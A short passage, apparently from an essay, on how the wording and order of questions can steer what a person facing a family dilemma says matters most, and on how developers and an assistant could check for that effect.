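The wording of a question can also steer the answer. "What do you hope to achieve?" invites the eldest to talk about the job, while "Who is counting on you?" invites them to talk about their parents. Tripathi's experiment suggests that even "It's your choice" may affect Americans and Indians differently.

Developers could measure this effect by having people with real family dilemmas answer the same questions in different orders and wordings, then rank their aims a week later. In a single conversation, an assistant can ask about the job and the parents in equally plain terms and check whether the answers agree. If the eldest puts the job first after one question and their father first after the other, the assistant should show them both answers before calling either aim deeper.
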